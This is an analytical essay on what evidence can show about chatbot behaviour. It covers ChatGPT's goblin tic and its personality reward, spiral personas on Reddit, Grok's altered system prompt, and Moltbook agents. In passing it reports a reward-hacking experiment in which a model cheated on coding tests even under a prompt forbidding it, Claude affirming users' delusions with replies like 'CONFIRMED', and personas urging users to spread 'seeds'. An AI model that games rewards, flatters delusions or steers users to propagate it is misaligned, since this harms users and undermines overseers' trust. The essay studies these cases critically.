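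The two shares also limit how often goblins could have appeared outside Nerdy. Of every 1,000 responses, 25 were Nerdy. If OpenAI counted responses containing the word, and all 25 Nerdy responses contained it, they made up two thirds of the total. Only 12 or 13 of the other 975 responses, or about 1.3%, could then have mentioned a goblin, so at most about 13% of ten-response conversations outside Nerdy did. The true figure was probably much lower, because it is unlikely that every Nerdy response mentioned one. If OpenAI counted repeated mentions within a response, the limit is higher, but goblins could have appeared in almost every conversation only if Nerdy responses averaged an implausible number of mentions. Someone who used Nerdy all the time could still have been right to complain about goblins.

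OpenAI argued that if the habit were simply a broad internet trend, it would have spread more evenly. But its clustering in the Nerdy personality is only weak evidence against such an origin. The blog Ace Linguist (2026) describes a trend of this kind, in which Tumblr users call themselves goblins, and mentions a reported 2024 deal for OpenAI to train on Tumblr data. A model that had learned from Tumblr that playful, nerdy people talk about goblins would mention them mostly when its instructions told it to be playful and nerdy. People who choose a nerdy personality may also ask more questions about fantasy games. The ratio of 78 gave OpenAI a good reason to investigate Nerdy, but it doesn't show how much of the difference came from the system prompt, the users or the training.

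### What the audit of rewards compared

In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers to a task, a *reward signal* scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring kinds of answer more likely. OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that did not. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it scored the creature answers higher in 76.2% of the datasets (collections of tasks).

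Both sets of answers were for the same tasks, so a difference in what users asked about can't explain the result. But 76.2% is the share of datasets with a preference for creatures, not the strength of that preference, so a tiny bonus for goblins could produce the same figure as an enormous one.

OpenAI doesn't say how many datasets it examined. The smallest number that gives 76.2% is 21, with positive uplift in 16. If the reward had no preference, each dataset would be like a coin toss, and the chance of 16 or more heads in 21 tosses is about 1.3%. That is fairly strong evidence of a preference if OpenAI chose the reward in advance. It would be weak evidence if OpenAI had searched 50 rewards for the most suspicious one, because the chance that at least one would show positive uplift in 16 or more datasets by luck is about 49%. But OpenAI already suspected its personality training because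 of the clustering in Nerdy, and it may have examined many more than 21 datasets.

The audit found a correlation, but answers with goblins were probably more playful in other ways too, and the reward existed to encourage playfulness. To separate the effect of the goblins from that of the other playfulness, one could replace "goblin" in each answer with a plain word such as "bug" and score the answer again. If the scores fell, the reward favoured the creature itself. Either way, training could have made the word more common, because it makes everything in a high-scoring answer more likely, including a goblin that did not raise the score.

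Rewards often have side effects like this. *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models* (Sodhi, Li and colleagues, 2026), posted on OpenAI's alignment blog a month earlier, warned that models trained to predict human preferences can pick up unintended biases from the data.

A reward can only strengthen words that the model already writes at least occasionally. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) illustrates this with an experiment in which judge models that favoured particular animals scored another model's output. The rules blocked the animals' names, but in one case they let through words that only implied a slug. The model already used such words in 17.1% of its candidate answers, compared with at most 0.3% for words implying any other animal, and the judge's scores favoured the slug words. In another case the words were about as common at first, but the judges didn't score them differently,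 and the researchers could not establish an effect.

ChatGPT probably mentioned goblins before the Nerdy reward made them more common. OpenAI acknowledges that the habit may have started before GPT-5.1, and Ace Linguist found goblins and gremlins in personal chats going back to GPT-4o, a much older model. The reward therefore explains why the creatures became common better than it explains why they were goblins.

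### How the habit spread beyond Nerdy

OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy prompt was in the context, so the audit did not explain why goblins also appeared without that prompt. To find out, OpenAI tracked how often the words appeared during training, with and without the prompt. Mentions rose by "nearly the same relative proportion" in both cases.

For example, the rate might have gone from 2% to 6% with the Nerdy prompt and from 0.02% to 0.06% without it. The first increase is 4 percentage points and the second is 0.04, but both rates tripled. A shared change in the model could produce this pattern if the prompt multiplied whatever tendency the model already had.

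The comparison is partly an experiment, because OpenAI deliberately varied the prompt. But it did not vary the reward, and anything else in training that encouraged creature metaphors could also have raised both rates. OpenAI concludes that the evidence "suggests" the habit transferred from Nerdy training. *The goblins are the paperclips*, a post on LessWrong, repeats this evidence but states "The reward leaked" without qualification.

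Figures in Learn AI Repeat's newsletter *ChatGPT Goblins* suggest that the spread was less even. It reports that between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, goblin mentions rose by 3,881% under Nerdy, 737% under Quirky, 265% under Friendly and 64% under the default personality, and fell under Efficient and Professional. If these figures are right, the Nerdy rate grew about 40-fold and the default rate only 1.6-fold, so the ratio between them grew about 24-fold. This doesn't necessarily contradict OpenAI, which was describing samples taken during training rather than finished models in use. But it suggests that the habit spread mainly to the other playful personalities and relatively little to the default one.

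Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, tested this kind of spread in two small open models. They generated thousands of answers that all mentioned goblins, then trained copies of each model to imitate them, each under a different system prompt. When they used the first line of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt, the habit stayed mostly confined to that prompt, where the copy mentioned goblins about 62 percentage points more often than under others. When they used "You are a helpful assistant" instead, one of the models, Qwen3-4B, mentioned goblins in 56.0% of answers under that prompt and 39.4% under others.

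How far the goblin habit spread depended on the model's earlier training. In the first result, a habit learned under a nerdy prompt hardly spread, which taken alone counts against OpenAI's explanation. Averaged over three training prompts, goblins appeared in only 0.4% of answers under other prompts. When Zhao and colleagues had first taught the model the same habit with no system prompt, the figure was 68.0%, compared with 46.4% after that first stage alone. So Nerdy training might spread goblins much further in a model that already mentions them elsewhere, and ChatGPT seems to have been such a model.

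These models learned by imitating examples that all contained a goblin, whereas ChatGPT's goblins apparently started out much rarer and became more common through rewards. Zhao and colleagues did use reinforcement learning in an experiment on coding problems, where a flaw let the model get full marks by cheating. Training under a prompt about expert programming raised the cheating rate from zero to 49.8% under that prompt, and the trained model cheated at a rate of 53.6% under another prompt that forbade cheating. Cheating is not a verbal tic, but this result supports OpenAI's general point that a rewarded habit can spread beyond the condition in which it was rewarded.

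### Goblins and frogs in the training data

A habit can also spread because OpenAI reuses some of a model's answers in later training. According to OpenAI, the reward favours a playful style, and some of the rewarded answers contain the tic, so the model produces it more often. OpenAI then uses some of those answers for *supervised fine-tuning*, in which a model learns to imitate given answers, and this makes the tic still more likely. The examples need not include the Nerdy prompt, so the model could learn to mention goblins in ordinary conversations.

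Imitation alone should keep a habit at roughly the same level. For the habit to grow, answers that contain it must be more likely to be reused for training. Suppose 1% of answers mention a goblin, and these are 1.5 times as likely as the others to become training examples. If the model imitates its examples faithfully, the share rises to about 1.5% after one round and 7% after five. A small preference can have a large effect if developers repeat the process, but OpenAI hasn't published the figures needed to estimate the effect for ChatGPT.

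The evidence for this loop is a search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data, which found "many" examples containing "goblin" or "gremlin". OpenAI does not say how many it found, how many examples the data contained in total, or how many of the matches came from earlier models rather than, say, from people asking for help with a fantasy story. The search shows that the model had examples to imitate, but not how much they affected its output.

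OpenAI also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tic words, but found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate. For this reason, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Verbal tics in frontier language models*, suggest reporting both the share of responses that contain a pattern and the share in which someone judges that it doesn't belong. Suppose 400 of 100,000 responses mention frogs, and 380 of those are about things like biology or garden ponds. Another 300 mention goblins, and only 30 of those are about folklore or games. Frogs are more common, but the unwarranted share is 0.27% for goblins and 0.02% for frogs.

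OpenAI doesn't report what share of the uses of "goblin" were unwarranted, so the increases of 175% and 52% may include legitimate uses. Engineers, for example, have long used "gremlin" to mean a mysterious fault. OpenAI also doesn't say whether it tested "raccoon" and "pigeon" on fresh data, as it did the safety researcher's two words.

### GPT-5.5 kept the goblins without the personality

OpenAI retired Nerdy in mid-March, and mentions of goblins and gremlins in GPT-5.4 Thinking fell. This intervention removed a system prompt from a model whose training was complete, so the drop provides little evidence about the reward. It does confirm that many of the mentions came from Nerdy responses, which OpenAI already knew.

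GPT-5.5 never offered the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 had. OpenAI doesn't say whether the comparison is with GPT-5.4 before or after Nerdy's retirement. This matters because before the retirement, the goblin rate outside Nerdy was about a third of the overall rate. If GPT-5.5 exceeded that overall rate, ordinary responses must have become roughly three times as likely to mention goblins.

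The habit persisted in GPT-5.5 without the Nerdy personality, but this doesn't rule out Nerdy as the cause. OpenAI had started training GPT-5.5 before it found the problem, so the model learned from data that already contained goblins. OpenAI does not say whether the Nerdy reward was also still in use, so we can't tell from GPT-5.5 what happens without the reward.

As a stopgap, OpenAI told GPT-5.5 in Codex never to mention goblins, pigeons or other creatures unless "absolutely and unambiguously relevant". People noticed the instruction soon after the model's release, and OpenAI published its explanation within days, according to Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy*.

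Meanwhile, outsiders ran their own checks. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* quotes the model-comparison site Arena, which plotted creature words in its own traffic and said the plot confirmed the pattern. Arena's version of GPT-5.5 had no instruction against goblins, so its data reflect the model's own habit better than data from Codex would. The post's writer then tried a few short prompts, ten times per model, and got very few goblins from GPT-5.5. For example, the model mentioned none in ten attempts when asked what it would want to discuss about fantasy and adventure. The writer took the low counts as evidence that training on human feedback was not the cause.

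Zero occurrences in ten responses only rules out rates above about 26%. Most of the prompts also required a one-word answer, which leaves no room for a metaphor. When the writer asked for a favourite word beginning with "g" and ending with "n", GPT-5.2 chose "goblin" eight times out of ten, although the increases OpenAI highlights were in GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. That prompt was measuring something other than the habit users had noticed.

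Other evidence came from users who had already seen goblins. In May, TidBITS's *ChatGPT's Goblin Obsession Evades OpenAI's Fixes* (2026) listed at least six goblin phrases from one long conversation about a presentation, including "The spreadsheet goblin is still a goblin." These phrases show that the habit had survived, but they count as only one transcript. Someone replying to the *Goblin Mode* post had told GPT-5.5 that he liked its goblins, and goblins then appeared every other turn.

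### The experiment that would settle it

To test the cause directly, OpenAI would have to train the same starting model with and without the Nerdy reward, keeping everything else equal. It would then give both versions identical prompts, with and without the Nerdy instructions, and count how often each mentioned goblins. If the version trained without the reward mentioned them far less in ordinary conversations, the reward was responsible for the difference.

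That comparison wouldn't show how the habit spread. To find out, OpenAI would also need to train each version with and without the recycled examples that mention goblins. If the reward raised the rate in ordinary conversations without those examples, the habit had spread directly. If it raised the rate only with them, the habit had spread through the recycled data. Each version would need several training runs, because reinforcement learning results can vary considerably from run to run. This would be expensive with a full-sized model, but a smaller one might be enough to test the mechanism.

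OpenAI's repair can't replace this experiment, because the company both removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. If goblins became rare in later models, either change could be the reason. Wu and colleagues report that OpenAI's September 2026 note on the writing of GPT-6 Sol and Luna sets out goals for reducing stock terminology and awkward phrasing and illustrates them with selected examples. The note doesn't provide a rate to check.

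## Spiral personas on public forums: what shared conversations can show

OpenAI could count mentions of goblins across ChatGPT conversations because it holds them. Outsiders can usually study only the conversations that users make public, and a conversation's content often affects whether anyone shares it. The best-known collection of shared conversations involves chatbots, mainly ChatGPT, that kept writing about spirals.

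### What Lopez collected

In *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, a LessWrong post, Adele Lopez (2025) investigates reports that chatbots were making people psychotic. She went through hundreds, perhaps thousands, of Reddit accounts by hand, and some on other sites. She found that psychosis was the exception. More often, users believed that their chatbot had "awakened" as a conscious persona, and they posted long texts on its behalf.

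The texts shared a peculiar vocabulary. "The Spiral" stood for consciousness, growth and unity among AIs, and "recursion" meant much the same. The persona's self-awareness was called "the Flame", and its user was often called a "Flamebearer". Many texts contained alchemical symbols, especially triangles, and used the word "ache" for the persona's lack of memory between chats. Users also exchanged "seeds", short prompts meant to bring out such a persona in someone else's chatbot, and "spores", which store one persona's details so that it can reappear elsewhere.

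Lopez found almost no cases that fit the pattern before January 2025, a small number over the next few months, and a sudden rise at the start of April. The vast majority of her cases began with GPT-4o, which had been available since May 2024, so she suspects that a ChatGPT update on 27 March caused the rise. The rise began before the memory update of 10 April, which users often gave some of the credit, and before the overly flattering version from late April, which many people blamed. The activity declined in August, when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o for a few days.

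She hedges much of this. She writes that it is "still not clear" what she was looking at, and she doesn't know whether the personas share an ideology or only some themes. She found few full transcripts. When a reader challenged her claim that most cases were clearly parasitic, meaning harmful to the user, she agreed that she might have overstated it and edited the post. In the comments she says that she had recorded 115 cases and guesses that there were 2,000 to 10,000 in all, but she is "not at all confident" in that estimate.

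### How rare conversations can fill a forum

*Conversation selection bias* is the distortion that arises when people keep or share conversations because of what they contain. Suppose that a share *p* of all conversations contain a theme. Users post a conversation with the theme with probability *a*, and one without it with probability *b*. The theme's share of the posts is then

*p*·*a* / (*p*·*a* + (1 − *p*)·*b*)

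The numerator is the share of all conversations that have the theme and are posted to the forum, and the denominator is the share that are posted there at all. If 1 conversation in 1,000 has the theme, and users are 200 times as likely to post it as any other, someone who reads only the forum would see the theme in 0.2/(0.2 + 0.999), or about 17%, of posts.

The result depends on the ratio of *a* to *b*, which we can't learn from the posts. A theme would also fill about 17% of posts if it appeared in 1% of conversations and users were 20 times as likely to post those as others, or if it appeared in 17% of conversations and users posted without regard to content. Collecting more posts would measure the 17% more precisely but wouldn't help us choose between these possibilities.

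A ratio as large as 200 can come from several modest preferences multiplied together. If a conversation with the theme is 10 times as likely as one without it to reach a forum, 4 times as likely to rise to the top once there, and 5 times as likely to match a collector's search, it is 200 times as likely to be collected.

### Who talks about spirals, and who posts

Some of the selection happens before anyone posts. People interested in mysticism are more likely to start a conversation that could turn to spirals, and those who enjoy the result are more likely to continue for weeks. Their choices raise the true share *p*, but *p* then depends on the users as well as the model. It doesn't show how often the model would raise spirals with someone who wanted help with a spreadsheet.

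Lopez lists an interest in mysticism, mental illness and heavy use of cannabis or psychedelics among the strongest predictors of who develops a spiral persona. These are plausible, but she collected only cases of people who had one. To show that cannabis use is a predictor, she would need to know how common it is among similar Reddit users who talked to ChatGPT and didn't develop a spiral persona.

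The decision to post probably distorts her picture most. She reports that personas very consistently led their users into a project, such as spreading seeds, founding a subreddit, publishing a manifesto or campaigning for AI rights. Almost all of these projects are public. If a persona had encouraged its user to keep a private diary, the case would not have entered the collection. The consistency is therefore weak evidence that such personas generally try to spread. One commenter similarly argued that a few of the many texts ChatGPT writes will happen to encourage copying, and people will copy those more than the rest, whether or not anything in the model aims at this.

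*Persona Parasitology*, a later post that develops the comparison with parasites, predicts that personas which get people to post a lot will do more harm than those in long private relationships, because a private relationship lasts only while the user can keep it up. If so, a public collection makes the typical case look worse than it is. The collection can't test this prediction because it lacks the private cases. The post also acknowledges that mild cases may be undercounted.

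Upvotes had less influence on what Lopez saw than on what a casual reader would see, because she searched small subreddits where a typical post had one upvote or none. Moderators of ordinary subreddits tended to remove spiral posts quickly. Selection can hide a theme as well as exaggerate it, and a casual reader might have concluded that spirals were rarer than they were.

The collector's search is another source of bias. Lopez calls the alchemical triangles a good sign that a spiral persona is present. But if she found some of her cases by looking for triangles, those cases aren't evidence that spiral personas tend to use them. She doesn't say how many she found this way. A collector could avoid the problem by choosing accounts by some other criterion, such as the user saying their AI had awakened, and then counting how many mention spirals, flames or triangles.

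### Samples that ignore content

A random sample avoids the bias from posting, because nobody chooses the conversations for their content. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenAI and academic co-authors, randomly sampled about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025. A language model then sorted one message from each by topic. Relationships and personal reflection accounted for 1.9% of messages, and games and role play for 0.4%.

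Those figures differ greatly from what public posts had suggested. A 2025 ranking by Zao-Sanders, compiled by hand from Reddit, Quora and online articles, put therapy and companionship first among uses of generative AI. Chatterji and colleagues think this method probably made the ranking unrepresentative.

Two other studies used conversations that users had made public through a link. These are probably less selected than forum posts but more selected than a random sample, since people also create links to show a chat to a friend or colleague. *ShareChat* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) gathered 142,808 such conversations from five chatbots through the Internet Archive. Writing made up 10.1% of requests and practical guidance 8.4%, compared with about 24% and 29% in OpenAI's sample in mid-2025. Yan and colleagues warn that people tend to share chats they find successful, interesting or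 novel, so mundane tasks may be underrepresented. But *ShareChat* also used a different model to sort the requests and averaged the results over five services, one of them built mainly for web search, so sharing may account for only part of the gap.

A closer comparison comes from *We analyzed 47,000 ChatGPT conversations. Here’s what people really use it for* (De Vynck and Merrill, 2025), a *Washington Post* article that covers only English-language chats with ChatGPT and sorts them using methods borrowed from OpenAI. About 10% of these shared chats appeared to be emotional, while OpenAI found that personal reflection and role play together made up 2.4% of its random sample. The newspaper's category is broader and includes, for example, asking ChatGPT about its own feelings. If the categories did match, the odds would be 0.10/0.90 among shared chats and 0.024/0.976 in the random sample,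 so users would be about four and a half times as likely to share an emotional chat as any other. Because the categories differ, the true ratio may well be lower.

The newspaper gives a margin of error of 4.36 percentage points for the 500 chats that people sorted by hand. This covers only the uncertainty in generalizing from those 500 to the full set of 47,000 shared chats. De Vynck and Merrill warn that shared chats may not reflect how people use ChatGPT overall.

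None of these studies counted spirals. In OpenAI's scheme, a message about the Flame might fall under personal reflection, role play, fiction or questions about the model itself. The nearest figure comes from *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic-led study of 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. The researchers used automated classifiers to look for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. They found a severe potential for distorted beliefs in 0.076% of the conversations, or about 1,140. In one group of these, which resembles Lopez's cases, users said they were prophets, gods or spiritually awakened, and Claude replied with words like "CONFIRMED".

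Sharma and colleagues don't say how large that group was, but by their labels it can't exceed 0.076% of conversations. That limit applies to one severe form of the theme, in one company's chatbot, eight months after the rise Lopez describes. The group might not include a persona that wrote about spirals without endorsing a delusion.

### What the random samples leave out

Even a random sample covers only the conversations available to draw from. Chatterji and colleagues excluded users who said they were under 18, users who had opted out of having their chats used for training, and users who weren't logged in. They also excluded deleted conversations and closed or banned accounts. If someone came to regret months of chats with a spiral persona and deleted them, those chats would be missing from the sample.

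A persona that develops over weeks is also hard to recognise in a small piece of text. OpenAI's classifier processed one message and up to ten before it. Anthropic's classifiers processed whole conversations but couldn't link different conversations by the same user.

Even a small share can mean many conversations, messages or people. Sharma and colleagues calculate that 0.076% of conversations would be about 76,000 a day for a chatbot that has 100 million daily. ChatGPT users sent about 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025, so the 0.4% for games and role play comes to more than 10 million messages a day. OpenAI has estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users show signs of emotional reliance on ChatGPT, which De Vynck and Merrill put at more than a million people.

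Lopez's highest guess, 10,000 cases, would be only 1 in 80,000 of the 800 million people who used ChatGPT each week. But one of her readers pointed out that most people write little or nothing online, and argued that if this is also true of people with spiral personas, a million could be affected. That is 500 times her lowest guess. The same posts fit both figures, which differ mainly in the assumed share of affected people who post. Lopez replied that perhaps 30% of the accounts were newly created, which suggests that the personas do prompt some people to post. We can't tell from the posts how many other affected people didn't post.

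Lopez found very few cases that didn't involve ChatGPT, and ChatGPT's popularity would explain some of this. Chatterji and colleagues cite an estimate that in April 2025 it had more than ten times as many visitors as either Claude or Microsoft's Copilot. If users of all three were equally likely to develop a spiral persona, Claude and Copilot would each supply fewer than one case for every ten from ChatGPT. The cases seem even more lopsided than that, and their timing fits an update to ChatGPT, so it is reasonable to suspect GPT-4o. The evidence is limited, though, because it doesn't compare cases per user and Lopez often had to infer the model from circumstantial evidence.

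### What a collection can establish

Selection bias does not undermine the claim that spiral personas exist. One account might be a joke, but 115 accounts with the same odd vocabulary are very unlikely to all be separate jokes. A random sample would be a poor way to discover such a pattern. If 1 conversation in 80,000 had the theme, OpenAI's sample of 1.1 million would contain about 14, scattered among several broad categories. By looking for unusual cases, Lopez could describe the seeds, the symbols and the typical course of events in more detail than the usage studies can.

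Her description would be easier to check if she had published the data behind it. One commenter asked for a table listing each case's date, anonymous user label, subreddit and features. Another suggested a private dataset for researchers, who could look for other words that occur disproportionately often, as "recursion" and "ache" seem to.

Dates are among the most useful information in a collection like this, because a dated post proves that the pattern existed by that day. Showing that the pattern didn't exist earlier is harder, partly because users founded many of the AI subreddits, and a subreddit can't contain posts from before its creation. ChatGPT's daily messages also increased nearly sixfold between June 2024 and June 2025, which would produce more posts on almost any theme. But growth spread over a year doesn't explain a jump within a few weeks, so something probably changed around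 the start of April.

The change may have been in what people posted rather than in what ChatGPT wrote. Sharma and colleagues faced a similar problem when they studied trends in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. The share with a moderate or severe potential for harm rose sharply around June 2025. They caution that users may have had fewer ordinary failures to complain about as models improved, which would give other kinds of conversation a larger share of the ratings. This corresponds to a fall in *b* in the formula. If *b* halves in the earlier example, the theme's share of posts rises from 17% to 29%, although the conversations are the same. A count of cases, like Lopez's, doesn't depend on *b*, but it would rise if people with spiral personas became more willing to post.

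### Did the theme arise independently?

If hundreds of people who had never heard of one another found their chatbots writing about spirals, that would be strong evidence of a tendency in the model. Lopez argues that the main themes "seem to have arisen independently in most instances". Her evidence is that some users were upset to find other people posting insights they thought were their own, and suspected theft.

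Their surprise suggests that they hadn't knowingly copied anyone. But in the few transcripts that Lopez found, the user had often started with a seed from somewhere else. When she tried several seeds on ChatGPT, about half produced a similar persona. If a hundred people paste versions of one seed, their transcripts show how models respond to it, but are hardly evidence of what models do without it. Someone who pasted a few lines about mirrors and recursion could still sincerely feel that they had discovered the rest on their own.

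Different models can produce the same persona because they were given the same text. One commenter, who described months in an altered state while using chatbots, had condensed his transcripts into a short "personality sigil". He reported that it brought back the same persona in Gemini, Grok, Claude and Kimi. All four had the sigil in their context, so the match doesn't show that they arrived at the persona independently. Shared instructions and memory can spread a theme in the same way.

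Lopez accepts in the comments that it is hard to tell whether the theme spreads by copying. She doubts that it does, mainly because the users seemed absorbed in their own AIs, often posting in subreddits with about ten subscribers and rarely writing about anyone else's AI. That is a fair argument against a close-knit movement, but people can pick up a seed without joining one.

A seed may also work as a trigger and contribute little of the content. Another commenter compared seeds to prions, misfolded proteins that cause other proteins to misfold. Prions pass on very little information, because the other proteins could already fold that way. A small experiment in the comments offers some support for this idea. Someone gave two models, Qwen3 and o3, text from a program that strings together new-age phrases, and both answered with more mysticism. Scrambled passages from two occult books had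 no such effect on any model tried. So a fairly coherent mystical prompt may be enough, even if no spiral persona helped write it, though a few informal trials can't establish this.

Better evidence comes from Claude Opus 4's conversations with itself. About one in six contained the spiral emoji, although no user was present to paste a seed. One commenter noted that the training text for that generation of Claude models probably ended before the posts of April 2025, so copying from those posts can't explain Claude's spirals. Some tendency in the models themselves therefore probably contributed to ChatGPT's spirals too.

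There may still be an older common source. John David Pressman, who also replied to Lopez, had been posting examples of models writing about their own self-awareness since at least 2023, and he sees the spiral as a new image for the same theme. His list of earlier themes includes recursion but also black holes, spiders and dreams, so it is broad enough to match a lot of mystical writing. He had never come across "the ache", which Lopez saw constantly.

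When a word recurs without copying, it may just be a habit of style. Lopez suggests that "the ache" might be what a sentient model would report. One commenter was more sceptical. They had asked most of the major models since ChatGPT-3.5 to write the best sentence they could, and noticed that the models reliably returned to a few images, such as an abandoned lighthouse.

An experiment could separate copying from a tendency in the model. Researchers would start many new conversations with memory off, randomly opening each with a popular seed, the same seed without its spirals, flames and recursion, or an ordinary question about dreams or loneliness. If spirals appeared often without the full seed, users could have reached them independently, but if they appeared only with it, copying would be the better explanation. OpenAI could also test Lopez's claim about the update by running the experiment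 on GPT-4o as it was before and after 27 March 2025.

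## Moltbook and Grok: themes that come from shared instructions and memory

Users spread spiral personas by pasting seeds into one chat at a time, but a company can put the same text into every conversation at once by changing a system prompt. Early on 14 May 2025, Grok, the chatbot Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to people who had asked about something else. SpaceDaily reports that when one user asked how many times HBO had changed its name, Grok answered briefly and then went into a rant about "white genocide". Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* gives an example in which the question was about a baseball player's salary.

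xAI gave its explanation late the next day. According to the statement, which Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* quotes, someone had changed Grok's prompt on X without authorization, and the change caused it to "provide a specific response on a political topic". The statement did not give the wording of the instruction.

### Why thousands of replies can be one observation

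Every reply Grok posted on X that morning had the same instruction in its context. The replies looked like strong evidence that Grok was obsessed, because the conversations were separate, the users didn't know one another, and the questions were unrelated. This is an example of *shared-context contamination*, in which a theme appears in many transcripts because they share instructions, memory or earlier text that contains it.

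Suppose Grok posted 10,000 replies that morning and 6,000 of them mentioned the theme. The margin of error on that 60% would be about one percentage point, but it would apply only to Grok's behaviour under that prompt. As evidence of how often Grok raises the theme under its other prompts, the 10,000 replies count as one observation because they all test the same prompt. Collecting more replies under that prompt would help as little as adding turns to a single long conversation.

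Some people worked out the cause before xAI confirmed it. The computer scientist Jen Golbeck told Newsday (2025) that she had sent Grok a photo from a dog show, asked "is this true?", and got an answer about white farmers. She concluded that someone had "hard-coded" the response, because chatbot answers usually vary and these kept making nearly identical points. Similarity alone is weak evidence, since a model can suggest much the same cat name six times without being instructed to. Stronger evidence is that the theme had no connection to the questions, started abruptly and stopped within hours.

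Grok also offered explanations, telling one user that it had been "instructed by my creators at xAI" to address the topic. After the fix, it told Mediaite that a fine-tuning update had given the topic too much weight (*Elon Musk’s Grok AI Can’t Stop Talking About ‘White Genocide’*, 2025), which contradicts xAI's account. The first answer may have been better because the instruction was still in the context. By the time Mediaite asked, Grok probably had no information about the cause. A user who saw only one of the answers couldn't have told whether it was based on an instruction in the context.

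xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts, which helps, but a published prompt may not contain everything that shapes a reply. When Grok praised Hitler that July, as NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reports, xAI blamed an update to code upstream of the chatbot, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025).

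### The agents on Moltbook

With Grok, one company could find the shared text and remove it. Moltbook is a harder case because thousands of people supplied the text. The forum, modelled on Reddit, opened in late January 2026, and only AI agents are supposed to post there. An agent here is a language model that a program runs on a schedule and connects to files and tools, so that it can read and post without a person operating it. Most of the agents ran on an open-source program called OpenClaw.

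Within days, agents on Moltbook were posting about their own consciousness, a lobster-themed religion called Crustafarianism and the obsolescence of humanity. Musk called this activity "the very early stages of the singularity". Security researchers then found that about 17,000 people were behind the 1.5 million registered agents, and journalists found that anyone could post as any agent through the site's unsecured database.

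In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) tried to separate posts that people had prompted from posts that agents had produced on their own. OpenClaw agents have a "heartbeat", which wakes them at regular intervals, at least four hours apart for Moltbook, to decide whether to post. Li reasoned that an agent left alone would post regularly, and that a person telling it to post would make the timing less regular. For each account, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by the average gap. This ratio, the *coefficient of variation*, is 0 for an account that posts exactly every four hours and about 1 for one that posts at completely random moments.

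The data covered 226,938 posts and 447,043 comments from 55,932 accounts over two weeks. Only 9,838 accounts had made the five posts that the method requires:

| Coefficient of variation | Li's interpretation | Accounts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Autonomous | 1,510 | 15.3% |
| 0.5 to 1.0 | Unclear | 2,941 | 29.9% |
| Above 1.0 | Human-influenced | 5,387 | 54.8% |

Li then looked for the origin of six widespread themes, including consciousness, Crustafarianism and hostility to humans, by finding the earliest post or comment containing certain keywords. Three came from accounts with irregular timing and one from an account in the middle group. Li couldn't classify the other two by timing. Since none came from a clearly autonomous account, Li concluded that the viral stories were "overwhelmingly human-driven".

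That result is weaker than it seems. Only 15.3% of the classified accounts counted as autonomous, so four accounts picked at random would have about a 51% chance (0.847⁴) of including no autonomous ones. The first account to use a keyword also may not have inspired the later posts. The keywords for consciousness included "existence" and "awareness", and they appeared in 14,783 posts and comments.

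Li's other evidence comes from a security breach that took the forum offline from 31 January to 3 February, after which owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Posts about consciousness fell from 10.2% of posts before the shutdown to 4.0% after it, and Li takes this as a sign that the theme depended on human effort. But the phrase "my human" fell further, from 17.2% to 4.4%. Li attributes that phrase to Moltbook's own instruction file, which suggested that agents share something they had helped their human with. So a fall of this size doesn't show that people were prompting the theme.

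### Problems with the timing method

An agent can post irregularly without human help. If it wakes every four hours and has a 50% chance of posting each time, its coefficient of variation is √(1 − 0.5), or 0.71, which puts it in the unclear group. *Autoreflection* (Lewis, 2026), a study of early Moltbook agents, lists other causes of irregular posting, such as replies to mentions, request limits, or a closed laptop.

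The shutdown itself causes a larger problem. Li calls it a 44-hour shutdown, but the times given in the paper are about 68 hours apart. An agent that posted exactly every four hours for the full two weeks, except while the site was down, would count as human-influenced because that one long gap would raise its coefficient to about 1.6. Li describes removing gaps of less than a second but doesn't mention removing this one.

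This may also undermine the main check on the method. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% were irregular, compared with 36.9% overall. Li takes this to mean that human-operated agents came back first. But accounts that returned so quickly had probably been active before the shutdown, so many would look irregular just because of the long gap in their record.

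Li acknowledges having no accounts known to be autonomous or human-prompted on which to test the method. Li also warns that errors may remain because the study went from data collection to manuscript in under three weeks. The study does show that manipulation was widespread on the forum. For instance, four accounts produced 32% of the comments in the first part of the study, nearly all on one day. It is still unknown how many of the posts about consciousness were prompted by people.

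Lewis instead looks for accounts that post too fast to be human. An agent called eudaemon_0 posted two comments of more than 700 characters less than a thousandth of a second apart. Nobody typed those into the site, but the owner could still have chosen the subject. The timing of a post is evidence about what triggered it, but even an agent that runs on a regular schedule works from files that somebody wrote.

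### The files the agents had in common

Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of AI Agent Communities*, used software to sort the titles of 106,136 English posts by agents into 150 clusters, which two of the researchers then grouped into six themes. Consciousness and identity was the largest theme, with 30.9% of posts, ahead of building software (22.0%) and cryptocurrency (18.0%). Its share was about three times that in Li's keyword count before the shutdown, partly because the theme includes posts about memory and autonomy that never use a word like "conscious". *How do AI agents talk about science and research?* (2026) found that identity and consciousness were the largest group of topics even in Moltbook's discussions of science.

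One of the posts the team quotes begins "Every morning I wake up with no memories and check my own diary", which may reflect the agent's instructions rather than a private discovery. Each time an OpenClaw agent starts, it loads a file called SOUL.md, which describes its character. The version in *Is this machine playing?* (2026), modelled on OpenClaw's, includes the lines "Each session, you wake up fresh. These files _are_ your memory." According to Lewis, OpenClaw's own template opens with "You're not a chatbot. You're becoming someone." The introduction to another default file, IDENTITY.md, describes the file as "the start of figuring out who you are".

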